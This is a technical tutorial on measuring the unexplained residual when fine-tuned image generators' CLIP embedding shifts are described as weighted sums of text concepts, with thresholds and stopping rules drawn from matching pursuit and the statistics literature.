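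The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to one model, where D is the number of directions in the dictionary:

**unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)**

On this curve, 16,384 directions leave 31% unexplained, a million leave 22%, and no dictionary size gets below 18.6%, a relative residual of 0.43. According to the survey, that limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries anyone trained and doesn't prove that other methods would hit it too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this caution. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The specialized dictionary had found directions that the general one missed. For the illustrator, a few dozen terms from printmaking and children's illustration may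 reduce the error more than another 10,000 common words.

The regression test doesn't work for her problem. When least squares uses a fixed list of concepts, the residual is an exact linear function of the shift, so the regression would predict it perfectly whatever its cause. She can instead compute the residual for each image pair and check whether it depends on the subject. If it is large for foxes and small for kitchens, fine-tuning probably changed the foxes in a way the list doesn't cover.

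A residual's size is also an uncertain guide to its importance. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. But in another experiment described in the survey, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's concept vectors had most of the effect. Replacing this component with another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced instead.

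### Changes that have no name

If the same error remains after the directions are improved and the vocabulary is enlarged, the residual may be a consistent change that no word describes, such as one artist's way of drawing hands, or a mix of unrelated, accidental differences. The illustrator should check whether the residual has a consistent direction before trying to name it.

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind to find where CLIP's text embeddings encode the "not" in a phrase such as "not a cat". They removed the part of the phrase's embedding that the plain concept, "a cat", explained, and ranked photographs using the residual, which is perpendicular to the concept. Their score was the probability that a photograph without a cat ranked above one with a cat, so random guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they ranked the same photographs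 using 1,000 random directions that were also perpendicular to the concept.

| Query | Residual's score | Random directions | Percentile among random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not A" (77 concepts) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 80th |
| "Neither A nor B" (200 pairs) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.5th |

For "not A", the result alone is weak evidence, because one random direction in five did as well. Two further checks are stronger evidence. The average cosine between residuals for different concepts was 0.65, compared with zero for random directions. When Alshehri and colleagues swapped residuals between concepts, using the one for "dog" to rank photographs for "cat", the score fell to 0.51.

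The residual for "neither A nor B" clearly carried information, but its scores were reversed. Photographs that contained the unwanted objects scored higher, apparently because the residual measured how prominent the objects were. Even a strong signal in a residual may not mean what one would guess, so the illustrator has to look at the pictures to interpret it.

Random directions are too easy a comparison here. Pictures vary much more along some directions than others, so even a residual of pure noise will tend to follow the directions of large variation and beat most random ones. She avoids this by flipping signs. For each image pair, she removes whatever the candidate list can explain, which leaves one leftover vector. The residual is the average of these vectors. She then flips the signs of a random selection of the vectors, averages all of them again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If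 the real average is longer than nearly all of the sign-flipped averages, the leftover vectors share a direction.

To see what that direction is, she computes the residual from half of the prompts and scores each image pair in the other half by how far it moved in the residual's direction. She then looks at the pairs with the highest and lowest scores. If the high-scoring pictures all have visible paper grain, she can add that missing concept to the list. If they look alike in a way she can't put into words, she can report an unnamed change, with the pictures as examples. If they have nothing in common, the residual is more likely to come from several small changes or from combinations of concepts.

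A vision-language model can help with the naming, but it will probably suggest something plausible for any set of pictures. In one study that the survey covers, descriptions of a language model's features scored 0.90 at predicting when the features were active, and still scored 0.87 when the autoencoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. The illustrator should therefore also ask the model to name a few random directions, mix these with the real one, and check whether the model can match the descriptions to new pictures.

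Part of the leftover error may come from rescaling the embeddings rather than from a visual change. Many programs rescale CLIP embeddings to length 1, which puts every picture on the surface of a ball. A straight line between two points on that surface runs through the inside, so every difference between embeddings points slightly inward. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) show in *DiRGeo* that a difference of length L has an inward part of length L²/2. At a length of 0.5, that is 0.125, or a quarter of the difference. They remove this part from each step in a sequence of gradually changing images. Pairs of generated pictures can be much further apart, so removing it pair by pair could overcorrect. A gentler check is to add the average base embedding to the candidate list as an unnamed direction. A clear drop in the leftover error would suggest that rescaling caused some of it.

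### Concepts that don't add up

Suppose "vivid" alone moves pictures by (4, 0, 0) and "abstract" alone moves them by (0, 3, 0), but a prompt asking for both moves them by (4, 3, 2). The extra 2 units appear only when the words are combined, perhaps because vivid abstract pictures tend to look like posters. No weights on the two words can reproduce those 2 units, so the relative residual is 2/√29, or 0.37. If the combination had produced (5, 3, 0), a larger weight on "vivid" would have made the fit perfect. An interaction therefore raises the minimum residual only if part of it cannot be reproduced by any weighting of the candidate concepts.

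To measure the interaction, the illustrator generates four pictures for each prompt: plain, vivid, abstract, and both. She then averages

**E(both) − E(vivid) − E(abstract) + E(plain)**

If the effects of two concepts add up, the average is zero apart from noise. Otherwise, the researcher adds the average to the candidate list as a joint direction and checks whether the error floor drops. The formula combines four pictures instead of two, so it needs roughly twice as many prompts as an ordinary concept direction for the same accuracy. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to test only the pairs with the largest weights.

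Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, measured how well adding object vectors represents a scene. They used an image generator to make 625 pictures of two objects each, such as a striped mug and a floral chair. The pictures covered every ordered pair of 25 patterned objects (five kinds of object in five patterns). They estimated a vector for each patterned object by averaging the embeddings of the scenes that contained it. They added two of these vectors and looked for the scene whose embedding was closest to the sum. In an editing test, they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding, added another's, and looked for the scene with the new object.

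| Task | Choices | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the scene from the sum of two objects | All 625 | 54% | 0.16% |
| Find the scene from the sum of two objects | Four | 81% | 25% |
| Find the scene after replacing an object | All 625 | 68% | 0.16% |
| Tell the edited scene from the original | Two | 95% | 50% |

The four choices included a scene with the same objects and patterns in a different combination. Addition clearly preserves a lot, even though the objects varied in size, shape and colour. But the right scene can be found when the residual is large, as long as every other scene is further away. Results on computer-rendered scenes of coloured animals are more informative about the floor. The sum of two object vectors explained 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of these images, and separate vectors for colours and animals explained 71%, leaving relative residuals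 of 0.40 and 0.54. An untrained encoder's vectors explained 53% and 34% of the variation, so some of the apparent additivity comes from the design of the scenes.

After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the separate colour and animal vectors, a simple classifier could still use the leftover to identify which colour belonged to which animal in 85% of scenes. Its accuracy at telling which colours and animals were present was only 5%. The picture book could have a similar problem. If fine-tuning made foxes red and houses blue, the words "red" and "blue" would give the same sum as if it had made foxes blue and houses red. Phrases such as "red foxes" would work better as candidates.

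Addition also worked less well when concepts overlapped. On rendered scenes of simple shapes, replacing an object gave the right scene every time when the two objects had nothing in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape. The illustrator should therefore test related pairs such as "watercolour" and "pastel", even if unrelated words gave good results. The experiments used objects in single images, so they don't show how well styles add up in an average over many images.

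### A procedure for measuring the floor

The illustrator should rule out noise first, because it can make every other test look like a success or a failure by accident.

1. Generate base and personalized images for at least 200 prompts like those in the book, with matching noise.
2. Fix the candidate list using a separate batch of images. Keep it well below 512 words, and add the average base embedding as an unnamed direction.
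3. Fit the whole list to the two halves of the prompts and compute the noise-corrected floor, averaged over about 20 random splits.
4. Repeat the fit with the same number of unrelated words. If their floor is nearly as low, shorten the list and start again.
5. Replace the text directions with image-derived ones for the same words, then try a larger vocabulary, then add joint directions for the main concepts. Recompute the floor after each change.
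6. Run the sign-flip test on what remains, and look at the pictures that score highest along it.

For one model, the results might look like this invented example:

| Stage | Floor | Squared leftover |
|---|---|---|
| Text directions, no correction for noise | 0.40 | 16% |
| Corrected for noise | 0.32 | 10% |
| Image-derived directions for the same words | 0.20 | 4% |
| "Cross-hatched" added from a larger vocabulary | 0.14 | 2% |
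| Joint direction for "vivid and abstract" added | 0.10 | 1% |

Here noise and mismatched directions each account for about 6 percentage points of the squared leftover, far more than the missing word does. Running the tests in a different order could change this split, since a joint direction may also correct some of the mismatch. If image-derived directions are impractical for all forty models, the relevant floor is 0.32, the one for text directions, because that is the list she will use. She should record each model's floor with the candidate list, encoder and prompts that produced it. A threshold that applies to all forty models can be no lower than the highest of their floors.

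## Setting the residual threshold

The highest floor among the forty models is only a lower limit for the illustrator's threshold. A threshold just above it may require a list of dozens of words that each explain very little, while a much higher one may make the list too crude to rank the models.

### FineXL at eight thresholds

Wang and Gao ran FineXL on their synthetic images with thresholds from 0.02 to 0.6. To measure accuracy, they fine-tuned a generator on a single style for ten different numbers of training steps, for example from 20 to 200, and ranked the ten versions by FineXL's weights. The explanation error is the average gap between a version's true rank and its computed rank. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random one scores 3.3 on average. The explained share in the table is calculated from the final residual.

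| Threshold | Concepts needed | Final relative residual | Explained share | Explanation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | never reached | 0.094 | 99.1% | – |
| 0.05 | never reached | 0.093 | 99.1% | – |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.098 | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.192 | 96.3% | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.280 | 92.2% | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.383 | 85.3% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.428 | 81.7% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.541 | 70.7% | 1.1 |

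The two strictest thresholds lie below the floor of about 0.093, so no list reaches them. A threshold of 0.1, just above the floor, needs 35 more concepts than 0.2 does. These add less than three points to the explained share and don't improve the ranking.

The explanation error stays at 0.7 as the number of concepts falls from 68 to 19, then rises to 0.9 with nine concepts and 1.1 with five. Wang and Gao chose a default threshold of 0.2, but by their measure 0.3 is just as accurate with 14 fewer concepts. They write that accuracy suffers above 0.4, but in their results it is already worse at 0.4.

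Going from 19 concepts to nine reduces accuracy only slightly. It adds about 0.2 to the average rank error, the same as swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of ten, which puts each of them one rank out. Even with five concepts, the error was 1.1, compared with 1.6 for VisDiff, the most accurate of the other methods on these images. Wang and Gao conclude that FineXL is not very sensitive to the threshold, and that seems right when the task is ranking models. One likely reason is that CLIP's concept directions are close to perpendicular on average, so the weight of "vivid" changes little when other words are added to the list.

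If all the thresholds cut off the same ordered list of concepts at different points, the results also show how quickly the benefit of each extra concept shrinks.

| Concepts | Residual before and after | Explained share added per concept | Average shortening of the residual per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 0.541 | 14 points | 12% |
| 6 to 9 | 0.541 to 0.383 | 3.6 points | 8% |
| 10 to 19 | 0.383 to 0.280 | 0.7 points | 3.1% |
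| 20 to 33 | 0.280 to 0.192 | 0.3 points | 2.7% |
| 34 to 68 | 0.192 to 0.098 | 0.08 points | 1.9% |

This is weak evidence for a general default. The results come from one synthetic dataset of 400 images, and Wang and Gao give no error bars, so the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 could be partly chance. Each model had also changed in only one respect, and a model that changed in several might need a longer list. Wang and Gao didn't compare thresholds on Style Transfer or WikiArt, where the explanation error at the default threshold was 1.6 and 1.4, about twice as high as on the synthetic images.

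FineXL's arbitrary word order also inflates the concept counts. The smallest set of candidates that reaches 0.3 can't be larger than 19 and is probably much smaller. Five words chosen in arbitrary order may also not include the word for the style the model learned, whereas matching pursuit starts with the word that matches the shift best. This may explain some of the accuracy lost at loose thresholds. If so, a better algorithm could use a threshold of 0.4 or more, but Wang and Gao didn't test this.

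### Relative, absolute and squared thresholds

Wang and Gao define the threshold in two ways. Their equation uses an absolute threshold, which it compares directly with the length of the residual. Their appendix, which contains the results above, uses a relative threshold, expressed as a fraction of the shift vector's length.

The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold matters when models have changed by different amounts. Suppose one model's shift has length 0.8, another's has length 0.25, and the absolute threshold is 0.2. The first model's concepts must reduce the relative residual to 0.25, which means explaining 94% of the squared shift. The second model's concepts only need to reduce it to 0.8, which means explaining 36%. A third model with a shift of length 0.15 would meet the threshold before FineXL added any concepts. But the loop checks the residual only after adding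 a concept, so it would return the first word it accepted, whether or not that word described the change. A relative threshold applies the same standard to all three models, so it is better for comparing forty of them.

A relative threshold still has to allow for sampling error, which is proportionally larger when the shift is short. A sampling error of length 0.08 is 10% of the first model's shift but 32% of the second's, so a relative threshold of 0.2 is reasonable for the first model but well below the sampling error for the second.

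A threshold on the residual's length is also easy to confuse with one on its squared length, which many statistical papers use. A threshold of 0.2 on the relative length requires the list to explain 96% of the squared shift. The same number applied to the squared length requires only 80%, which corresponds to a relative residual of 0.45. On Wang and Gao's images, the first threshold requires 33 concepts and the second requires eight.

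### Stopping rules from statistics

Lu lists four stopping rules for orthogonal matching pursuit: stop at an exact fit, when the residual falls below a tolerance, when no remaining direction correlates with the residual, or after a fixed number of steps. The floor rules out an exact fit here. The other three rules have theorems behind them, but most of these assume the data is an exact weighted sum of s dictionary directions plus random noise that is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. A shift vector meets neither condition exactly, because part of it matches no word and pictures vary more in some directions than in others.

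In the formulas below, r_k is the residual after k concepts, p is the number of candidates, and d is the number of coordinates (512 here). In the examples, the shift has length 1.

#### A fixed number of concepts

If the illustrator knew s, she could stop after s steps. Without noise, matching pursuit finds the right concepts under the coherence condition given earlier. Kallummil and Kalyani (2018), in *Signal and Noise Statistics Oblivious Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, quote a similar guarantee for noisy data. It requires the noise to be small compared with the smallest true weight, and any s + 1 directions in the dictionary to be nearly perpendicular. For five concepts, no two words can have a cosine above 0.41, so "watercolour" and "pastel", with a cosine of 0.6 in the earlier example, would break the condition.

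The more basic difficulty is that she doesn't know s. If part of the change has no name in the dictionary, s may not even have a true value.

#### No remaining match

The second rule stops when no candidate has a noticeable match with the residual. Cai and Wang (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise*, derive a cut-off for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate. One version of their rule is to stop when

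**largest match with r_k ≤ 2σ√(ln p)**

Noise alone is very unlikely to produce a match above this level. Cai and Wang prove that the rule finds exactly the right concepts with high probability if the dictionary meets the coherence condition and every true weight is at least twice the cut-off. When concepts overlap, the weights must be even larger.

A clear advantage of this rule for the illustrator is that it can stop at the floor. In the four-coordinate example, the residual left after "vivid", "abstract" and "grainy" matches none of the three words, so the rule stops at 0.14. A residual threshold of 0.1 would continue the search until the candidates ran out.

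But the rule can still produce a very long list. If the noise has length 0.2 and is spread evenly over 512 coordinates, σ is about 0.009, and the cut-off for 100 candidates is 0.038. A word can qualify by explaining as little as 0.14% of the squared shift. Many such words would be statistically significant but describe no visible change, because they only correct the mismatch between text and image directions.

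She can also adapt the sign-flip test to find the cut-off without assuming that the noise is spread evenly. She subtracts the shift vector from each image pair's difference before flipping the signs, so each average contains only noise. She then records each average's largest match with any candidate and sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these matches.

#### The discrepancy principle

The discrepancy principle stops at the first k for which

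**|r_k| ≤ b**

where b is the length of the noise. A complete and correct list would leave a residual about as long as the noise, so a much shorter residual means that the list has started to fit the noise.

Stankewitz (2022), in *Early stopping for L^2-boosting in high-dimensional linear models*, explains the trade-off by splitting the squared error of the approximation into two parts: the part of the true signal that the chosen directions miss, which shrinks with every step, and the noise they have fitted, which grows. The best place to stop is where the sum is smallest. That depends on the signal, so no number of steps fixed in advance is right for every case. The residual alone isn't enough to find this point, because it keeps falling as the directions fit more noise.

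A short list absorbs too little noise to damage the approximation much. If the noise is spread evenly, 33 directions chosen in advance absorb only about 6% of its squared length, and picking the best-matching words instead raises that somewhat. The bigger problem for the illustrator is that a word chosen because it fit the noise looks just like any other word on the list.

To use the rule, she needs an estimate of b. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, study the case in which the data are an average of repeated measurements, as a shift vector is. Their estimate is the ordinary standard error:

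**b ≈ √( Σ |xᵢ − v|² / (n − 1) ) / √n**

Here xᵢ is the difference between the two images for prompt i, v is the average of those differences, and n is the number of prompts. If individual differences typically lie 0.6 from their average, 100 prompts give a noise length of 0.06, or a relative noise of 0.12 for a shift of length 0.5. If she generates several images per prompt, she should average them within each prompt first, because images from the same prompt are not independent. The resulting noise estimate should roughly agree with her estimate from two random halves.

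The veto in the title is an older theorem that rules out a guaranteed solution for this class of problems when the noise level is unknown. Harrach and colleagues prove that the estimate above is good enough for solutions to converge to the true one as measurements accumulate, whatever the noise distribution, provided the measurements are independent, unbiased and of finite variance. The proof covers smooth methods that adjust all the weights at once, but not methods that pick words one by one.

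Harrach and colleagues also show how the rule can fail. In rare cases, the measurements lead to a large underestimate of the noise, and the method then fits the data far too closely. The resulting errors can be so large that the average squared error doesn't converge. Their method therefore includes an optional "emergency stop", which limits how closely it may fit the data regardless of the noise estimate. For the illustrator, a maximum number of concepts would serve the same purpose.

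Cai and Wang prove a stronger result for matching pursuit, but its conditions are hard to meet here. The rule recovers exactly the right concepts if the noise is no longer than b, the coherence condition holds, and every true weight is at least

**2b / (1 − (2s − 1)μ)**

where μ is the largest cosine between any two concepts. With b = 0.2 and a perfectly perpendicular dictionary, every weight has to be at least 0.4. Since the squared weights then add up to 1, the guarantee covers at most six concepts. If there are three concepts and μ is 0.1, every weight has to be at least 0.8, and three weights that large would make the shift longer than 1. The guarantee can't apply at all.

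Two other results from Cai and Wang are more useful, because they show that the concepts selected first are the least likely to be wrong. With three perpendicular concepts and noise of 0.05, any concept with a weight of at least 0.17 enters the list before any wrong one does. Cai and Wang also give a looser stopping threshold that keeps out wrong concepts altogether. For three perpendicular concepts, this threshold is about 4.5 times the noise, or 0.22 when the noise is 0.05. When the noise is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.89, which would leave most of the shift unexplained.

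Stankewitz's guarantee doesn't require the signal to be a sum of only a few concepts. It states that the squared error at the stopping point is, with probability approaching one, at most seven times the smallest squared error at any step, plus a term that grows with the number of steps and the error in the noise estimate. The permitted residual rises as the list gets longer:

**|r_k|² ≤ b² × (1 + 8k ln(p) / d)**

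This is the version for normal noise, rewritten in terms of total length. With 100 candidates and 512 coordinates, the limit on the squared residual rises by 7% of the squared noise for each concept. After ten concepts, the limit on the residual is 1.3 times the noise. The constant 8 comes from the proof, so it is probably stricter than necessary.

The theorem also requires a dictionary that can reproduce any vector at all, which means one with no floor. A dictionary like that would need at least 512 words, and its lists would mean very little. With a realistic dictionary, the residual may never fall to the noise level, and the rule would keep adding words until none were left. A simple remedy is to treat the unnamed part of the shift as additional noise:

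**lowest sensible threshold = √(floor² + noise²)**

"Floor" here means the noise-corrected floor. In the invented example at the end of the last section, the floor with text directions was 0.32 and the noise was 0.24, so the lowest sensible threshold for that model would be 0.40.

#### The residual ratio

Kallummil and Kalyani avoid estimating the noise by looking at how much each new concept shortens the residual. While true concepts are still missing, the right word can shorten it a lot. Once they are all on the list, only noise remains, and even the best-fitting of the other candidates shortens it very little. The rule runs matching pursuit for a generous number of steps, k_max, and keeps the list up to the last k for which

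**|r_k| / |r_(k−1)| ≤ Γ(k)**

Γ(k) is the square root of a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters (d − k)/2 and 1/2. This distribution describes the fraction of a random vector's squared length that remains after one unrelated direction is removed. The quantile is taken at level α / (k_max(p − k + 1)), where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. Dividing α this way accounts for the number of candidates and steps, since the best of many irrelevant candidates will fit better than a single one. With 512 coordinates, 100 candidates, up to 100 steps and α = 0.05, Γ is about 0.98, so a concept has to shorten the residual by at least 2%.

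The rule finds exactly the right concepts with probability above 1 − α − 1/d under the same near-perpendicularity condition as before, but with somewhat less noise. In Kallummil and Kalyani's simulations, with six true directions among 256 to 900 candidates, it did almost as well as matching pursuit given the number of true directions.

They also used it to look for outliers in four small real datasets and compared it with cross-validation, which chooses the list length that best predicts held-out data. In three of the four datasets, cross-validation found every outlier reported in earlier work but wrongly flagged 10, 31 and 41 other observations. The residual-ratio rule flagged two extra observations in total, though it missed two reported outliers in the fourth dataset. For the illustrator, this is a reason to use held-out prompts to check a list but not to choose its length.

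Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), in *EarlyStopping*, describe a version of the rule that stops at the first small improvement, so it doesn't need to run to the end. It stops when

**|r_(k+1)|² / |r_k|² ≥ 1 − 4K ln(2p/α) / d**

where K is a constant that the user chooses. If the signal is a sum of only a few directions, the error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible with probability at least 1 − α. Ziebell and colleagues warn that the result can be sensitive to K, and Wang and Gao's figures show how sensitive. With 100 candidates and α = 0.05, K = 1 stops the search when the next concept would shorten the residual by 3.3% or less. If each concept had achieved the average for its row in the second table, the search would stop after nine concepts. With K = 0.5, the limit is 1.6%, and the search would still be running after 68.

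Ziebell and colleagues recommend letting the search run slightly too long, then choosing, from the lists it produced, the one that minimizes the squared residual plus a penalty for each concept. This makes the result less dependent on the exact stopping point, but the size of the penalty is another constant to choose.

Early stopping mainly saves computing time, which matters when there are thousands of observations and candidates. With a few hundred candidate words, the illustrator can run matching pursuit to the end and look at the whole residual error curve.

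### A procedure for choosing the threshold

These rules test whether a word fits better than noise would, but the illustrator wants to know whether a shorter list would still rank the models correctly. The rules are most useful for setting the range she chooses from.

1. For each model, measure the relative noise and the noise-corrected floor, and combine them into the lowest sensible threshold.
2. Run orthogonal matching pursuit through the whole candidate list, and record the residual and the refitted weights after each concept.
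3. Take a few adapters and generate images with each at about ten strength settings. This gives sets of versions in a known order, as long as she uses only the range in which the effect keeps growing.
4. For each list length, rank the versions by the weight of the main concept and compute the explanation error. Repeat this on about 20 random halves of the prompts to see how much the error varies.
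5. Plot the residual and the explanation error against the number of concepts. Choose the loosest threshold before the explanation error rises by more than its usual variation.
6. If that threshold is below the limit from step 1, add prompts or improve the concept directions before using it.
7. Generate images for a new batch of prompts, keep the words and weights fixed, and check the residual and the ranking again.

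In step 5, she should compare list lengths on the same halves of the prompts, because pairing reduces the noise here too.

In step 7, the new batch should have as many prompts as the old one. If the list has absorbed little noise, the new residual will be about as long as the old one. If it has absorbed a share f of the squared noise, the old residual is too short and the new one is too long by the same amount in squared length, so

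**f ≈ (new residual² − old residual²) / (2 × noise²)**

For example, with noise of 0.2, a residual that grows from 0.26 to 0.33 means the list absorbed about half of the squared noise. She should then loosen the threshold or collect more prompts. A large increase can also mean the new prompts cover different subjects, so both batches should contain a similar mix of foxes, kitchens and villages.

### Applying it to FineXL's results

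Wang and Gao don't report the noise for their synthetic images, but the floor gives a rough upper limit. If the noise is spread evenly, a hundred candidates can remove only about a fifth of the squared noise, so with a floor of 0.093 the noise can't be much more than 0.1. The lowest sensible threshold is therefore also about 0.1, which takes 68 concepts. Going that low doesn't reduce the explanation error, which stays at 0.7 up to a threshold of 0.3 and is higher at 0.4, so the procedure selects 0.3, with at most 19 concepts.

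The comparison has no error bars, so a threshold of 0.4 can't be ruled out. If the increase of 0.2 in the explanation error were due to chance, nine concepts would rank the models as well as 19. Repeating the comparison on random halves of the prompts would help settle this, and repeating it with matching pursuit would show how much of the increase comes from FineXL's word order.

The reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2 is stronger for real personalized models, because sampling error alone leaves a relative residual of 0.20 to 0.24 at Wang and Gao's recommended sample sizes. A threshold of 0.2 therefore leaves no room for anything the words fail to describe. A threshold of 0.3 leaves room for an unexplained part of about 0.18 to 0.22, since the sampling error and the unexplained part add as squares. That may still be too little for text directions, whose mismatch with image changes can be much larger.

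The illustrator can therefore start from 0.3, but she should expect to adjust it. If the lowest sensible threshold is below 0.3 for 38 of her 40 models and 0.4 for the other two, she doesn't have to loosen the threshold for all of them. For those two, she can generate more images if the main cause is noise, or look for missing words if the main cause is the floor. If neither helps, she can keep 0.3 for the rest and report the two with their larger residuals.

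## Deciding how many concepts to report

With a threshold of 0.3, the illustrator could get up to 19 concepts for each of her forty models, or 760 weights. She won't read them all and doesn't need to. The threshold determines how many concepts the fit must include, but how many she should look at depends on what she wants to do with the list and how many items a person can take in.

These two numbers are far apart in FineXL's results. At the default threshold of 0.2, it needs 33 concepts on the synthetic images, although each model there had learned only one style. Wang and Gao leave concepts with small weights out of the charts of their explanations, and the caption doesn't give the cut-off. Leaving them out is reasonable, because 33 concepts don't mean 33 separate changes. Many of the small ones probably just correct the mismatch between text and image directions. But the residual of 0.192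 is for all 33 concepts, and the residual for the charted concepts alone is larger.

### What trimming does to the residual

Suppose the full fit leaves a residual r, and d is the sum of the omitted concepts, each multiplied by its weight. If the other weights stay the same, the short list leaves r + d unexplained. In a least-squares fit, r is perpendicular to every concept on the list, so it is perpendicular to d as well, and Pythagoras gives

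**|residual of the short list|² = |r|² + |d|²**

Many small weights can add up to a large d. Suppose the shift has length 1, the chart shows five of 33 concepts, and the other 28 are perpendicular with a weight of 0.08 each. Each explains only 0.64% of the squared shift, but together they explain 18%. Omitting them raises the relative residual from 0.19 to 0.46 and lowers the explained share from 96% to 78%.

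The loss is larger if the omitted concepts point in similar directions. Ten perpendicular concepts with weights of 0.05 account for 2.5% of the squared shift. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, they account for 14%, as much as a single concept with a weight of 0.37. The ten concepts could be words for paper texture, such as "grainy", "rough" and "fibrous", each too weak to appear on the chart, so the reader would miss one of the larger changes. FineXL's near-synonym filter would remove most of these words, but a list built without one could easily contain them.

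A fixed cut-off on the weights doesn't prevent this. *ConSim* (2025), which tests how well explanations help a reader predict a classifier's output, shows only concepts with a normalized importance above 0.05, from sets that sometimes held 500. If the illustrator applied the same cut-off to her weights, she could leave out a hundred perpendicular concepts just below it that together account for almost 25% of the squared shift.

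Refitting the remaining weights after dropping concepts recovers part of the loss, because the remaining concepts can represent some of what the dropped ones contributed to d. The residual after refitting is the one to report. In FineXL's threshold results, lists of five and eight concepts left residuals of 0.54 and 0.43, two to three times that of the full 33-concept explanation.

An honest report gives the top few concepts, the residual of that short list, and the number of concepts omitted. For one of the illustrator's models, it might read like this invented example, with weights as fractions of the shift's length:

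> The shift makes the images more vivid (+0.62), more abstract (+0.45), grainier (+0.28), less pastel (−0.20) and more cross-hatched (+0.15). These five concepts explain 73% of the squared shift and leave a relative residual of 0.52. Another 14 concepts, all with smaller weights, would raise the explained share to 92% and lower the residual to 0.28.

### Which concepts to leave out

The size of a weight is a poor guide to what a concept contributes when concepts overlap. If the illustrator removes one concept and refits the rest, the squared residual grows by

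**w² × (1 − s)**

w is the concept's weight, and s is the share of its direction that the other concepts on the list span. If the concepts are perpendicular, s is zero and the increase is the squared weight.

Suppose "vivid" has a weight of 0.90 and "vibrant" −0.60, with a cosine of 0.95 between them. These could be the two longest bars on a chart, and the second would look like a large decrease. But "vivid" accounts for 90% of the squared length of "vibrant", so removing "vibrant" and refitting adds only 3.5% of the squared shift to the leftover. The weight of "vivid" is then 0.33, which describes much better how vivid the pictures became.

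To shorten a list, she can therefore drop the concept whose removal increases the residual error least, refit, and repeat until the list is as short as she wants. Exhaustive search is better when it is practical.

### The number of concepts as a dial

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, leave the choice of length to the person who will use the explanation. They describe the difference between two datasets as a transport map, a rule that moves each point in the first dataset towards a place in the second. Their k-sparse maps may change only k features of the data. Their k-cluster maps divide the data into k groups and move each group by its own average shift. The operator raises k for a closer fit or lowers it for a simpler explanation, and can consult this measure at each setting:

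**PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved data, target data) / W²(original data, target data)**

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one dataset into the other. The measure is 0% if the map moves nothing and 100% if the moved data match the target exactly.

PercentExplained has the same form as FineXL's explained share but uses a larger total, the squared Wasserstein distance. This equals the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for differences in spread and shape, while FineXL's explained share covers only the distance between the averages. A list of concepts could therefore explain 96% of a shift vector and still have a low PercentExplained, if most of the change cancels out in the average.

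Kulinski and Inouye's example with online comments shows how large this difference can be. They compared comments about women with comments about men, using nearly 30,000 words as features. One kind of map, a mean shift, adds or subtracts the same amount of a word in every comment. The other uses optimal transport, which lets the change in each comment depend on its other words.

| Words in the explanation | Explained by mean shift | Explained by optimal transport |
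|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 16.8% |

After five words, 97% of the difference remains, either in thousands of small changes or in the way words occur together. The mean-shift curve is already flat at that point, but this means only that the next few words won't help. The operator also needs the curve's height to judge how much the explanation leaves out.

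Their other example uses 1994 US census data on age, education and income. A comparison of averages showed that women had a 20% lower chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Kulinski and Inouye then divided the data into four clusters, because a fifth added little to PercentExplained. In one cluster, made up of middle-aged people with bachelor's degrees, the chance of a high income was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women, a gap that a longer list of average differences would not have revealed.

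Separate short lists for portraits and landscapes may likewise be more useful to the illustrator than one long list for both. But more groups mean more weights to read. Four groups with five concepts each have 20 weights per model, about as many as the full list she was trying to shorten.

Kulinski and Inouye assume that, within one kind of map, lowering k never makes the map harder to interpret. They didn't test this with readers, and work on CLIP suggests that the choice of words matters too.

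### Fit and coherence

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal parts of CLIP's image encoder in words. Its method, SITH, splits the weights of an attention head, a component that moves information between parts of an image, into directions. It writes each direction as a sum of text concepts with non-negative coefficients. The paper compares three ways of choosing 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts per direction.

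The simplest takes the words with the highest cosines to the direction. These words go well together but fit the direction poorly, and adding more barely helps because they mostly repeat one another. Non-negative matching pursuit fits much better, but its words seem less related, even when there are only five. The third method, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), changes the rule for choosing the next concept:

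**score = match with the residual + λ × average cosine with the concepts already chosen**

With λ at zero, COMP is ordinary non-negative matching pursuit. A larger λ favours words that resemble the ones already on the list. With λ between 0.2 and 0.4, COMP's reconstructions stayed close to the original directions and its lists were more coherent than matching pursuit's. None of the three methods fully reproduced every direction, even with 50 concepts. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the coherence on a five-point scale, so the results don't show that people would find COMP's lists clearer.

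One of COMP's lists consists of "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The list is coherent because all five entries express one idea, which most people would sum up as "red". FineXL's filter tries to remove this kind of repetition.

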